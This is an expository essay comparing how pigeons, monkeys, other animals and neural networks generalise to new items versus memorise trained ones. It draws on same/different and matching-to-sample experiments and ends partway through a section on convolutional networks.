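# Whether trained learning systems generalise to new instances or reproduce trained responses

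## What a test with new items can and cannot show

Generalisation is the use of earlier learning in new cases. Psychologists have studied it in animals for more than a century, and engineers measure it in nearly every machine-learning system they build. An animal or a program that answers correctly after training may have learned the task well enough to handle any example of it, or it may have learned only how to respond to the training examples and others that look like them. Both kinds of learner can get the same score on the training examples, so experimenters also test them on new ones. Much of the argument in both fields is about what a high score on the new examples establishes.

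Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, trained pigeons to sort medical images and got a clear success and a clear failure from nearly the same procedure. Each bird worked in a closed chamber with a touchscreen. It pecked an image of breast tissue a few times, and then a blue and a yellow button appeared beside the image, one for benign tissue and the other for malignant. The bird got a food pellet for a correct choice. After a wrong choice it got no food and saw the same image again until it chose correctly. Four pigeons trained on 24 full-colour slides, 12 benign and 12 malignant, for 144 trials a day. They started at 50% correct, the rate expected from guessing, and reached 85% within 15 days. They then trained for five more days on rotated and mirrored copies of the slides, meant to discourage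 rote learning.

The program mixed 24 slides that the birds had never seen in among the usual 144 trials. Either button brought food on these test trials, so the rewards could not teach the birds the answers. Two of the birds had trained on the slides that were new to the other two, which rules out a lucky choice of easy test slides. The birds also had no questioner in view who could give the answer away, unlike Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

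The researchers repeated the cycle at two higher magnifications. They also ran the same kind of test with three other types of image, using four birds for each: tissue slides in a single purplish hue with the brightness evened out; mammograms (breast X-rays) with or without microcalcifications, small calcium deposits that can accompany cancer; and mammograms of masses that a biopsy had found to be benign or malignant.

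| Images | Trained images per bird | Accuracy on trained images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, full colour | 24 at each magnification | 87% | 85% |
| Tissue, single hue | 24 | 85% (end of training) | 70% |
| Microcalcifications | 20 | 83% | 69% |
| Masses | 20 | 71% | 50% |

The pigeons had far more difficulty with the masses than with anything else. After 80 days of training, two birds had reached about 80% accuracy and the other two about 60%. On new masses, the group scored exactly at chance on the first day and 44% over the next four, and even the two better birds showed no reliable transfer. Levenson and colleagues conclude that the birds had memorised the training images. Radiologists scored about 80% on similar masses, so the images contained usable information that the pigeons had not found. From the training records alone, however, the two better birds would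 have seemed close to the birds trained on tissue images.

### Resemblance and rules

A trained response is the action that training has linked to a particular item, such as pecking blue when a certain slide appears. The mass birds showed item-specific learning, meaning that they learned a response to each training slide but nothing that applied to other slides.

Trained responses usually spread a little, though. In 1956 Guttman and Kalish published an experiment in which they rewarded pigeons for pecking at a patch of yellowish-green light, at 550 nanometres, and then showed them other wavelengths. The birds also pecked at these, often at wavelengths near 550 and less as the colour moved further away. This pattern is called a generalisation gradient, and Honig and Urcuioli later reviewed the 25 years of pigeon research that followed. The spread is called stimulus generalisation: the animal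 gives a trained response to a new item because it resembles a trained one, and responds more weakly as the resemblance falls. A pigeon pecks at 560 nanometres because the light looks much like the one at 550, without having worked anything out.

A rule is a relation or procedure that determines the right answer whatever the items are. For example, "choose the one that matches" works for apples, ducks and shapes that nobody has drawn before.

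Stimulus generalisation is enough to explain the tissue result. The new slides came from the same hospital's routine cases as the trained ones, with the same stain and scanner. A new malignant slide will probably look more like some of the 12 malignant slides the bird knows than like any of the benign ones, so a bird that treated each new slide like the trained slide it most resembled could score very well without a rule. The errors fit this account. The benign slide that the pigeons most often got wrong had densely packed cells, which can look like a sheet of cancer at low magnification. One of the malignant slides they missed had few cells and a lot of the pink supporting tissue typical of the benign set. "Densely packed means malignant" is arguably a rule, but it is based on appearance and misclassifies benign slides with densely packed cells.

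Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008), in *Concept Learning in Animals*, attribute this kind of sorting largely to stimulus generalisation, together with learned discrimination between the classes. They describe experiments in which pigeons used four keys to sort photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs, so chance was 25%. Birds trained on one photograph per category scored 27% on new photographs, those trained on four scored 45%, and those trained on twelve scored 62%. However, the birds with twelve took 22 days to learn their training set, while those with one took only 6. Zentall and colleagues suggest that with more examples in memory, a new photograph is more likely to resemble one of them. In another of these experiments, the birds saw 2,000 photographs over 50 days, none of them twice, and their accuracy still rose from 25% to about 70%. These birds could not have recognised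 a picture they had seen before, but they could still have used resemblance, since pictures in the same category tend to look alike.

The birds may have failed with the masses because each had only ten benign and ten malignant examples to learn from, too few for such subtle features. Their chance score reflects what they had learned from that training, and does not show that no pigeon could learn to tell benign masses from malignant ones.

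The review *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* attributes the pigeons' skill to "nothing but ordinary pattern recognition". That seems fair, and the skill is still useful. Levenson and colleagues propose using pigeons to check whether a new display or a new way of compressing files spoils diagnostic images. For that work, a bird has to classify new slides from the same source correctly, and it can do so by their resemblance to the trained ones. When a slide looks unlike the trained ones, resemblance gives either no guidance or the wrong guidance.

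### Why accuracy on trained items settles nothing

An experimenter can sort the items at random so that there is no rule to learn. Vaughan and Greene did this in 1984 with 320 slides, 160 rewarded and 160 not, and their pigeons learned to tell the two sets apart. Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) report that some of those memories lasted at least two years. They also point out that the scoring method could not show how many slides the birds had memorised, since a bird could score above chance by memorising far fewer than 320.

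Their own experiment was designed to supply that number. Two pigeons learned to go left or right for each picture, with the side assigned at random, and the researchers kept adding pictures over 700 sessions. One bird ended at 73% correct on a pool of 1,825. Suppose that it was always right about pictures it remembered and guessed about the rest. If it remembered a share *m* of the pool, its accuracy would be

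*m* × 100% + (1 − *m*) × 50%.

Setting that equal to 73% gives *m* = 0.46, or roughly 840 pictures. Cook and colleagues fitted the model to the last months of data and estimated 822 pictures for this bird and 845 for the other. They add that they cannot tell from the model whether each bird remembered about 830 pictures completely or far more in part.

Neural networks can memorise on a far larger scale. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network gives the right outputs for a collection of examples, the training set, and after that the weights normally stay fixed. To test the network on other examples, engineers keep some back, usually from the same source, and score the network on this held-out test set. The new tissue slides served the same purpose for the pigeons. Examples from a different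 source, or made in a different way, are out-of-distribution. The pigeons were tested on such examples too. When Levenson and colleagues compressed single-hue slides by factors of 15 and 27, the birds' scores fell from 94% on the uncompressed slides to 79% and 73%. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, complicate testing further because they can use examples or feedback in the prompt, the text a user gives them, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

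Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether networks could learn arbitrary labels, as Vaughan and Greene's pigeons had. They gave every training photograph in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a random label. With the true labels, an image-recognition network called Inception, which had about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on held-out photographs. With random labels and the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training set but only 9.78% on held-out photographs, about what guessing would achieve. A larger version fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The networks could also fit labels attached to images of random noise.

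A network can therefore score perfectly on its training photographs without learning anything that applies to new ones. The 85.75% is nevertheless evidence that networks trained on true labels do more than memorise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses why this is a puzzle for theorists. On the classical account, a learner generalises because it can express only simple patterns, but these networks generalise well even though they can evidently express almost anything.

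A network can also memorise some items while learning a regularity from others. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, whatever the share of random labels, but their error on held-out photographs rose steadily with that share. The networks had learned the remaining pattern and memorised the exceptions. Memorising can sometimes help with new items. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks which had first fitted random labels sometimes did better when they later trained on fresh photographs, and under other conditions did worse. Since random labels contain no rule, the benefit must have come from something about the photographs themselves.

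### The criteria of Katz, Wright and Bodily

In *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (2007), Katz, Wright and Bodily set out three conditions that a transfer test, a test with new items after training, should meet before anyone concludes that an animal has learned a rule. They had in mind tasks such as judging whether two pictures are the same. Their own pigeons and monkeys had to train with a large set of pictures before they did as well on this task with new pictures as with old ones.

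*Test items must be new and unlike the trained ones.* If they are new but resemble trained items, stimulus generalisation may explain the result. Katz and colleagues add that a test trial should not pair a new item with a trained one, because the trained item may reveal the answer. *Long-term Retention of Many Visual Patterns by Pigeons* (von Fersen and Delius, 1989) reports an experiment that illustrates this problem. Three pigeons had learned to pick any of 100 rewarded shapes over any of 625 unrewarded ones. The shapes were allocated at random, so there was no rule to learn. The pigeons scored 77.5% on trained pairs and 85.7% when a new shape replaced the unrewarded one. They still scored 75.4% when a new shape replaced the rewarded one, apparently by avoiding the shape they knew to be unrewarded. They scored 51.3% with two new shapes, the only test in which they could not use their memory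 of the trained shapes.

*The test items must not be repeated.* An animal that sees the same test items repeatedly may learn the answers during the test, and a language model that gets feedback between questions could do the same in context. Where new items are scarce, Katz and colleagues accept either first-trial performance, which is accuracy on each item's first appearance, or statistical evidence that scores held steady over the repeats. The pigeons saw each new tissue slide once a day for five days, but the 85% comes from the first day.

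*Accuracy on new items must equal baseline*, that is, accuracy on trained items in the same sessions. Researchers call this full transfer, and anything between chance and baseline partial transfer. Katz and colleagues illustrate the trouble with partial transfer by supposing a baseline of 90%, a transfer score of 70% and chance at 50%. Perhaps the animal applies a rule on a share *r* of the new trials, with its usual 90% accuracy, and guesses on the others. Then

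90*r* + 50(1 − *r*) = 70,

so *r* = 0.5, and the animal uses the rule half the time. But 70% can come about with no rule anywhere. Half the new items might look enough like trained ones to bring 90% accuracy while the other half look like nothing the animal knows and bring guesses. Or every new item might look moderately familiar and bring 70%. If the figure is an average over several animals, half of them may have the rule and half may have nothing. The arithmetic has the same weakness as the estimate of 830 remembered pictures, since one average fits several mixtures. Scores for individual items and individual animals can separate some of these possibilities, because under stimulus generalisation the errors should gather on the items that look least like their trained counterparts.

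The demand for full transfer may be too strict in one respect. An animal can have a rule and also remember the trained items, and the memory will raise its baseline above any score it can reach on new ones. Pigeons may do this. In one of the photograph experiments that Zentall and colleagues describe, sessions with a fixed set of 40 pictures alternated with sessions of pictures the birds had never seen, and by the end the birds scored 85% on the fixed set and 66% on the new pictures. Katz and colleagues reply that an animal that really has the rule should reach baseline under some set of conditions, and that experimenters should look for those conditions. They do not count a shortfall in a single test as proof that a species lacks the ability.

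In another respect, full transfer is too weak a test, at least by itself. In *Stimulus generalization*, Stevenson (1966) trained pigeons to peck at a light of 550 nanometres and not at one of 574. Some of the birds then pecked most at 538 and 544, wavelengths for which they had never been rewarded. Evidently, being further from the unrewarded wavelength increased pecking more than being off the rewarded one reduced it. So similarity to the trained items, both rewarded and unrewarded, can produce responses to new items as strong as any to the old ones. Full transfer excludes stimulus generalisation only when the new items are also unlike the trained ones.

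Small samples make it hard to tell whether animals do as well on new items as on trained ones. On the first day of the microcalcification test, the four pigeons scored 83% on trained images and 69% on new ones, but this 14-point gap was not statistically significant. Finding no significant difference is much weaker than showing that performance was equal, and with four animals it may mean very little.

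By these standards, the birds trained on tissue slides did well on repetition and on accuracy, which differed by only two points between new and old slides. They did not meet the demand for dissimilar items, and probably no bird could on this task. Pathologists judge tissue by how it looks, so a malignant slide that resembled no known malignant slide would be an odd test for anyone. Tasks like matching don't have this limit, because any two pictures can be the same or different, so researchers who study rules prefer them.

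From here on, a system "understands the task" if it answers by using a rule that covers new items. The 85% score of the pigeons tested on tissue slides is good evidence of a skill that works on slides of the same sort, but it does not establish that the pigeons used such a rule. Some writers require more for understanding, such as the ability to state the rule or explain why it holds.

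## Pigeons and monkeys judging whether two pictures are the same

Researchers mostly use two tasks to test whether an animal can learn a rule. In the same/different task, the animal sees two pictures and makes one response if they are identical and another if they are not. In matching to sample, it sees one picture, the sample, and then picks the identical picture from two alternatives. An animal can get the trained trials right in either task without using the rule, and researchers took several decades to work out how pigeons were doing this.

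Wright, Katz and their colleagues gave nearly identical versions of the same/different task to rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and pigeons. A picture appeared on a screen, and rhesus monkeys had to touch it 10 times and pigeons 20 times. A second picture then appeared below the first, along with a white rectangle. The animal earned a reward by touching the lower picture if the two were the same, or the rectangle if they differed. The next trial began 15 seconds later. Capuchins saw both pictures at once and could choose straight away. Each session had 100 trials, half of them with identical pictures.

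### Training with more pictures

The animals started with eight pictures. Eight pictures make 64 pairs if it matters which one is on top, and 8 of those pairs are identical and 56 different. Once an animal had learned these, the researchers tested it with new pictures. They then repeatedly doubled the training set, up to 128 pictures for the monkeys and 1,024 for the pigeons, and tested the animals again after every doubling except the first, to 16. Each test lasted six sessions, with 90 trials on trained pictures and 10 on new ones in each session. The researchers picked test pictures that looked unlike the trained ones and unlike each other, and used each one only once.

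Katz and colleagues report that pigeons trained on eight pictures showed no sign of having learned the same/different rule. As the training set grew, the pigeons and both monkey species did better on new pictures, until they were as accurate with these as with the trained ones. The monkeys reached this full transfer by 128 pictures and the pigeons by 256. Pigeons had not previously shown full transfer on a same/different task with only two pictures per trial.

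One likely reason is that larger sets contain too many pairs to memorise. A set of *n* pictures makes *n*² possible pairs, so 8 pictures make 64, 128 make 16,384 and 256 make 65,536. Cook and colleagues' pigeons remembered roughly 830 pictures, which suggests that a bird could easily learn 64 pairs one by one but could hardly learn 65,536.

Larger training sets might instead have helped because new pictures were more likely to resemble trained ones. That is probably why larger sets helped pigeons sort photographs into categories. But resemblance is harder to exploit in the same/different task. Every trained picture appears in both kinds of pair, so a new picture's resemblance to a trained one doesn't help the animal decide whether to touch the rectangle. Katz and colleagues also compared the animals' scores with human ratings of how similar the test pictures were to the trained ones, and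 found little or no correlation. They acknowledge that this check works only if pigeons and monkeys see similarity roughly as people do.

The animals might also have improved just because they had practised for longer. To test this, the researchers kept one group of pigeons and one rhesus monkey on the original eight pictures and gave them the same tests at the same points in training. Another group of pigeons stayed on the eight pictures and took a single test at the end. Neither group of pigeons transferred, although the birds that took every test had seen 420 new pairs. The monkey improved on its second and third tests, then fell back to chance on the fourth. Katz and colleagues suggest that too much training on a few pictures may block learning of the relation, though a single monkey is limited evidence.

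These results cast doubt on many older experiments in which researchers trained pigeons on a handful of pictures, saw them fail, and concluded that the species could not learn the rule. Other early experiments found partial transfer. Blaisdell and Cook (2005) describe one with pairs of slides, in which pigeons averaged 60–65% on new pictures but had clearly also learned about particular trained ones. They argue that the two kinds of learning trade off against each other, so the score may understate how well the birds had learned the rule.

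### Displays of many items

Pigeons had done much better when the displays held more than two items. In experiments from 1997 on, Young and Wasserman showed them arrays of 16 small icons, either all alike or all different. The birds learned to tell the two kinds of array apart and could still do so with new icons.

A bird could manage this without comparing any icon with any other, by responding to how varied the array looks as a whole. Entropy is a measure of that variety. If a share *p*ᵢ of the icons is of type *i*, the entropy of the array is

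*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

An array of sixteen identical icons has an entropy of 0 bits, while an array of sixteen different icons has 4 bits, because each icon makes up 1/16 of the array. When Young and Wasserman mixed repeated and different icons in the same array, the pigeons chose "different" less often as the entropy fell.

Two icons have an entropy of 0 bits if they match and 1 bit if they don't. A bird that has learned to treat 0 as "same" and 4 as "different" should tend to call two different icons "same", since 1 is much closer to 0 than to 4. When Young, Wasserman and colleagues reduced the arrays to two icons, the pigeons responded "same" in one experiment and performed at chance in another.

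Monkeys have similar trouble on a harder version of the task, in which they must match one array of icons to another by whether the icons within each are alike. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues, 2011) describes baboons that solved the task with 16 icons per array but dropped to chance as the number fell to two. The study's own five capuchins, given a large set of two-icon displays, were still about 49% correct after 9,600 trials.

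A bird that responds to the variety in an array is following a kind of rule. The rule works for icons the bird has never seen, and it always gives the right answer with arrays of 16. But the experimenters had a different rule in mind, which was to judge whether the icons are the same or different, and they could only tell which rule the bird was using from displays on which the two rules disagree. New icons don't help because, as Colombo and Scarf (2020) point out in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, an array of new icons is not really new to an animal that responds to its entropy, or variety. Katz and colleagues therefore insist on displays of two pictures. They argue that an animal that judges whether objects differ should be able to do so with only two. Zero variety is also equivalent to sameness when there are two pictures, so it hardly matters which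 of them the animal detects.

### Three ways to match to sample

The pigeons trained on eight pictures had clearly learned something, and Wright's matching experiments give the best idea of what it might have been. In *Learning Strategies in Matching to Sample*, Wright's pigeons pecked at cartoons on a screen in the floor of their chamber, as they might at seeds. The sample appeared in the centre, and after the bird pecked it, two more cartoons appeared, one on each side. If the bird pecked the one that matched the sample, it got a few grains of wheat on top of the picture. If it pecked the other, it spent 8 seconds in the dark and then repeated the trial.

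In 1988 Wright and his colleagues trained some pigeons on two cartoons, a duck and an apple, and others on 152. The birds trained on two cartoons learned the task in an average of 25 sessions, while those trained on 152 took 360. On new cartoons, the birds trained on 152 scored 80%, the same as on the trained ones, and the birds trained on two did no better than chance.

At the time, most researchers thought that birds like these learned a separate if-then rule for each sample, such as "if it's a duck, choose the duck." Such rules would not help with a new picture, such as a bunch of grapes. Alternatively, a bird might see the three pictures as a single pattern and remember whether to go left or right for each of the only four patterns that two cartoons can make.

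To test for if-then rules, Wright added grapes as a third cartoon. Three cartoons make 12 displays, because any of the three can be the sample, either of the other two can be the wrong choice, and the right choice can be on either side. He trained each bird on six of the 12 and held back the other six. He balanced the two sets so that in each, every cartoon was the sample twice, and appeared once on each side as the right choice and once on each side as the wrong choice. After training, he mixed the six untrained displays with the trained ones for 10 sessions. Then he gave the birds 50 trials with new cartoons, each used in only one trial.

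An untrained display is a new pattern made of familiar parts, so it separates birds that know the patterns from birds that know the parts:

| What the bird has learned | Trained displays | Untrained displays of the same cartoons | New cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole displays | Accurate | Chance | Chance |
| If-then rules | Accurate | Accurate | Chance |
| The matching rule | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |

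Wright expected the birds to learn if-then rules. His first birds, which had to peck the sample once on each trial, performed at chance on both the untrained displays and the new cartoons, so they had apparently learned each display as a whole.

He then varied how many times the birds pecked the sample. Birds that pecked it once or not at all learned individual displays, while birds that pecked it 20 times learned the matching rule. In the version published in 1997 as *Concept Learning and Learning Strategies*, the 20-peck birds scored about 80% on new cartoons, equal to their baseline. In an earlier run, with a looser standard for ending training, the 20-peck birds scored slightly below baseline.

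Birds that pecked 10 times scored in between, averaging 66% on new cartoons and 78% on trained displays. The four birds scored 60%, 66%, 68% and 70% on the new cartoons, so the average did not come from some birds learning the rule and others learning nothing. Each bird seems to have partly learned the rule and relied on remembered displays for the rest of its accuracy.

Wright thinks that pecking the duck 20 times made the bird attend to the duck itself. When it then pecked the right choice, it might have noticed that it was pecking the same thing again. With no pecks required, all three cartoons appeared at once, and the bird had no particular reason to compare the middle one with the others. In an unpublished test that supports this explanation, Wright turned the duck upside down. The birds that had learned displays dropped to chance, even when the duck was only the wrong choice, but the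 20-peck birds had no trouble.

But more pecking did not always help. Two birds that had to peck 40 times scored only 70% and 66% on new cartoons. Wright suggests that with so many pecks a bird may respond more to its own pecking than to the picture, or that these birds needed more training. Colombo and Scarf describe pigeons that pecked 20 times but failed to transfer after training with only two stimuli, while others that trained with three succeeded. In a later split-set experiment, pigeons transferred to the untrained displays but not to new pictures, the pattern expected of if-then rules. Whether they pecked once or 20 times made no consistent difference. The effect of pecking evidently depends on other details of the procedure, and researchers have not identified all of them.

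Chimpanzees can learn particular displays as well. Farrer reported in 1967 that three chimpanzees which seemed to have mastered matching had memorised his 24 four-choice displays. He had not balanced the displays, so an animal could learn which picture to pick in each one and ignore the sample. An experimenter can detect this by leaving out the sample and checking whether the animal still chooses correctly.

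Yet chimpanzees can also learn the rule from only two kinds of object. Oden, Thompson and Premack (1988), in *Spontaneous Transfer of Matching by Infant Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, trained four infants for about 800 trials on measuring cups and bolt locks. They then tested the infants on new objects and on pieces of fabric, and rewarded every response, right or wrong. The infants scored 85% on the objects and 84% on the fabrics, compared with 86.5% at the end of training. On the first trial with each new pair, including pairs of foods, they were right 77% of the time. Farrer's result was therefore probably due more to his displays than to chimpanzees' abilities.

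### Why the first trial matters

In most experiments, animals get food during the test only for correct responses, so they can learn from their first trial with a new item and do better on the second. Oden and colleagues avoided this by rewarding every response, which they could do because infant chimpanzees kept choosing the match anyway.

Thomas and Noble (1988), in *Visual and olfactory oddity learning in rats*, tested rats on the oddity task, in which the animal has to choose the one item that differs from the others. The rats pushed scented ping-pong balls aside to get food. Two of the balls had the same smell, such as almond, and the third had another, such as lemon. The odd ball was always on the left or the right, so chance was 50%. There was food in both places, so a rat could not find the odd ball by smelling the food. After some practice problems, three rats worked through 300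 problems of five trials each.

The rats got 45% correct on the first trial of a problem, 67% on the second and 70% on the third to fifth. A rat that had learned the oddity rule would have done well on the first trial. These rats had learned to stay with a smell that had just brought food and to switch if it had not, a strategy that works with any smells. Two of them used it well enough to score 71% on the second trial. The third needed longer, scoring 57% on the second trial and 67% after that. A researcher could easily have reported the average over all five trials, about 64%, as partial transfer of the oddity rule.

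In a companion experiment, Thomas and Noble gave four other rats a new set of objects on every trial. The rats stayed at chance through 300 of these one-trial problems, although they had earlier learned to pick the odd object when the same three objects were repeated across trials.

According to Thomas and Noble, no study of oddity in pigeons up to then had reported first trials separately. They still single out one, by Lombardi, Fachinelli and Delius, as sound because its pigeons never got food for their choices on the test problems and so could not have learned the answers from rewards.

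### Fear of novelty and other causes of failed transfer

An animal that has learned the rule can still do badly on its first trial with new pictures. Zentall (2021), in *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans*, points out that pigeons are wary of unfamiliar things, so their accuracy usually drops at first when new pictures appear. An experimenter may mistake this drop for a failure to learn the rule.

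The best evidence of such disruption comes from two sea lions, Rio and Rocky. Kastak and Schusterman (1994), in *Transfer of visual identity matching-to-sample in two California sea lions (Zalophus californianus)*, trained them to match 30 painted shapes, in 15 problems of two shapes each, then tested them on 15 new problems at a time. On her first test, Rio scored 60% on the first two trials of each problem and over 90% on the next four. She inspected 15 of the 30 new shapes with her whiskers, sometimes vocalising at them, but did this on only 6 of 30 trials with familiar shapes. On her second test, she reacted this way to only 3 of 30 new shapes and got 12 of the 15 first trials right, which is better than chance.

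Kastak and Schusterman conclude that Rio knew the rule all along and that novelty had distracted her. They may be right, but by her second test she had also practised on 15 more problems, which could have taught her the rule while getting her used to new shapes.

Rocky's results are harder to interpret. On her first test she got 13 of 15 first trials right, then fell to chance on the trials that followed. She got 7 first trials right on her second test and 11 on her third. The 11 was not reliably above chance, and was one fewer than Rio's 12. Kastak and Schusterman still count the third test as a pass, partly because Rocky got at least three of the first four trials right on 14 of the 15 problems. At least 12 problems on her second test would also meet that standard, since she made only three errors in total on the second to fourth trials across the 15 problems. Yet Kastak and Schusterman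 attribute her scores on those trials to learning within each problem. A measure based on four trials therefore cannot distinguish an animal that has learned the rule from one that learns each new problem very quickly.

Fear of novelty doesn't explain all the failures in other species. Thomas and Noble reply that their rats had encountered all 16 smells early in training, so only the combinations were new, and that the rats seemed no more hesitant on first trials than on later ones. Wright's untrained displays are stronger evidence against the objection, because they contained only the familiar duck, apple and grapes, and the birds that had pecked once or not at all still performed at chance.

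Zentall favours tests that avoid new items. In one experiment he describes, pigeons learned either to match or to mismatch with four colours, and each sample always came with the same non-matching alternative. For example, a bird shown a red sample might always have chosen between red and green. On test trials, the experimenters replaced either the red or the green choice with another familiar colour that the bird had never seen with a red sample. The matching birds did much worse when red was replaced and only slightly worse when green was, as one would expect. The mismatching birds showed the same pattern even though green was their correct answer, so they seem to have found the matching colour and avoided it.

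This is good evidence against the old view that pigeons simply learn the correct choice for each sample, but weaker evidence that they learn a general rule. A bird that had learned "if red, avoid red" and a similar response to each of the other three colours would behave the same way. Only a test with new colours could show whether it had learned anything more.

With new colours, though, stimulus generalisation is a problem again. Zentall's early pigeons learned to match red and green and then did fairly well with yellow and blue, but Colombo and Scarf object that pigeons see yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green. The birds also did well in a later experiment that moved from shapes to colours, where resemblance could not have helped. Colombo and Scarf object to that result too, saying that pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly anyway.

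Colombo and Scarf still agree with Zentall on the larger question, arguing that pigeons transfer as well as monkeys once experimenters require enough pecks and train with enough stimuli. In the comparison they draw, both species could match when the test involved a new colour and a new shape, but not when it involved two new shapes. Further changes to the procedure might remove that limit too, but until someone finds them, a failed test is no evidence that the animal had learned the rule.

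### Fish and honeybees

Gjinaj, Dadda and Miletto Petrazzini (2025), in *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure*, trained three groups of ten guppies to swim towards whichever of two cards matched a third. One group saw two colours, another saw two shapes and the third saw 12 shapes. Each fish had 12 trials a day for 20 days. All three groups learned the task, and the fish did particularly well as the stimuli became more complex. This is some evidence against the fish learning what to do shape by shape, because 12 shapes should then have been harder than two. But the fish were never tested with new shapes, and each of the 12 shapes had been the sample 20 times by the end of training, so a fish could still have learned a separate if-then rule for each one.

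An earlier experiment with cleaner fish, which Gjinaj and colleagues describe, is more informative because it used 400 shapes and showed each only once, so every trial tested the fish on new shapes. The fish performed above chance within 200 trials. Honeybees have passed a test in which the new stimuli resembled the training stimuli even less. Bees trained to match blue and yellow could also match vertical and horizontal stripes, and bees trained on the stripes could match the colours.

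## Neural networks judging whether two shapes are the same

Engineers have given neural networks a task much like the pigeons'. The network receives a picture of two shapes as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. It returns a number between 0 and 1, and anything above a set threshold counts as "same".

Matthew Ricci, who worked on some of the early experiments, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that whether two shapes are the same is the simplest question one can ask about an image without asking about its features. A network can recognise a cat by its ears and whiskers, but no feature of one shape shows whether the shape beside it is identical. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a network must instead describe each shape separately and then compare the two descriptions to decide.

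Many of the experiments use the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 puzzles that Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. In the first puzzle, a program draws two closed, wavy outlines on a white background, and the network has to judge whether they have the same shape. The program can draw any number of pictures, so it is easy to hold some back for testing. But the held-out outlines have the same thin black line and sort of curves as the training outlines, so a network that could compare only outlines of this sort would pass. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* likens the usual held-out test to experiments in which animals sort new photographs into categories they have learned. As with the tissue slides, a high score doesn't show how the network would do on items that look different.

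### Small networks, 2018

In 2018 the standard tool for recognising images was the convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture and combines the results over several layers. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine such networks on each of the 23 puzzles, with a million pictures for training and another million for testing. The networks learned many of the puzzles about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. They did consistently worse on the puzzles about sameness, and on two of these even the best network scored little better than chance. In one of those two, one shape mirrors the other, and Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, note that people had learned it from about six examples.

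The 23 puzzles differ in their pictures as well as their rules, so Kim and colleagues built a second test that used the same pictures for two tasks. Each picture contained two small squares filled with random black and white pixels. Some networks judged whether the squares were identical, and others judged whether they were side by side or one above the other. They trained ten networks at each setting on 20 million newly generated pictures and measured how quickly accuracy rose. They held no pictures back for testing, because they wanted to know whether a network that could learn the task with one kind of picture could learn it as easily with another.

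Every network learned the position task almost at once. On the same/different task, larger squares were no harder than smaller ones. A square of 3 × 3 pixels can have 2⁹ = 512 patterns and one of 7 × 7 can have 2⁴⁹, or more than 560 trillion, so the networks can't have been memorising patterns. Larger pictures were much harder, and once they were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the networks never did better than chance.

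Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learned "subtraction templates". Each template is a filter with a positive region and a negative region, and identical squares that fall on the two regions cancel out. Each template works for any pattern, but only when the squares are a particular distance apart in a particular direction. Widening the picture from 60 to 180 pixels creates roughly ten times as many such arrangements, and the network needs a template for each. The researchers inferred these templates from the pattern of successes and failures and did not look for them inside the networks. If the researchers are right, the networks had learned to handle new items but only in familiar positions, which no column of Wright's table for his pigeons describes.

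Kim and colleagues also tested a relation network, which is designed to compare parts of an image, on coloured shapes. Each time, they left one of the 12 combinations of two shapes and six colours out of training. A network might see cyan circles and green squares, for example, but no cyan squares. On average, the networks did not transfer to the missing combination. By contrast, a network that received each of the two random squares through a separate channel learned the same/different task easily. Kim and colleagues concluded that networks need some way of separating objects, such as attention, before comparing them.

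In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on the same/different puzzles. It learned them and did well on held-out pictures. Kim's team had used networks with at most six convolutional layers, so their failure in 2018 was partly due to the networks' size. According to Funke and colleagues, other researchers had cited the 2018 results as evidence that networks without feedback between layers could not learn the relation at all.

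### Shapes drawn in a different way

Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, objected that testing on held-out pictures from the same drawing program could not settle the question. They kept the task the same but wrote programs that drew pairs of shapes in nine other ways, including regular and irregular polygons, filled shapes, coloured outlines, arrows and bent lines. They trained ResNet-50 on 28,000 pictures of the original wavy outlines, then tested it on 5,600 pictures of each kind.

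Each network's score is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen "same" picture a higher output than a randomly chosen "different" one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a badly placed threshold between "same" and "different" does not lower the score. The networks scored above 0.9 on new wavy outlines. They scored at least 0.8 on the polygons, which look most like the training shapes, but less than 0.8 when the line around an irregular polygon was two pixels wide instead of one. On filled shapes, coloured outlines, arrows and bent lines they scored 0.7 or below. Versions with 18 to 152 layers showed the same pattern. Performance fell as the shapes looked less like the trained ones, as one would expect of stimulus generalisation.

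Some of the new pictures may have been harder, but networks that had trained on the bent lines could tell them apart, so the difference between those lines was not too fine for the networks to detect. Two different bent lines are mirror images of each other, and an animal with the same/different rule might overlook such a small difference.

Training on more kinds of shape helped, as larger sets of pictures helped the pigeons, but did not solve the problem. When Puebla and Bowers trained networks on nine kinds and tested them on the tenth, most scores rose, but every type of network still did poorly on bent lines. They then trained networks on all ten kinds and tested them on four new ones. The networks scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on rectangles and worse on the other three, one of which was the familiar bent lines with a single horizontal stroke added to each. When the networks erred, they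 usually called different shapes the same.

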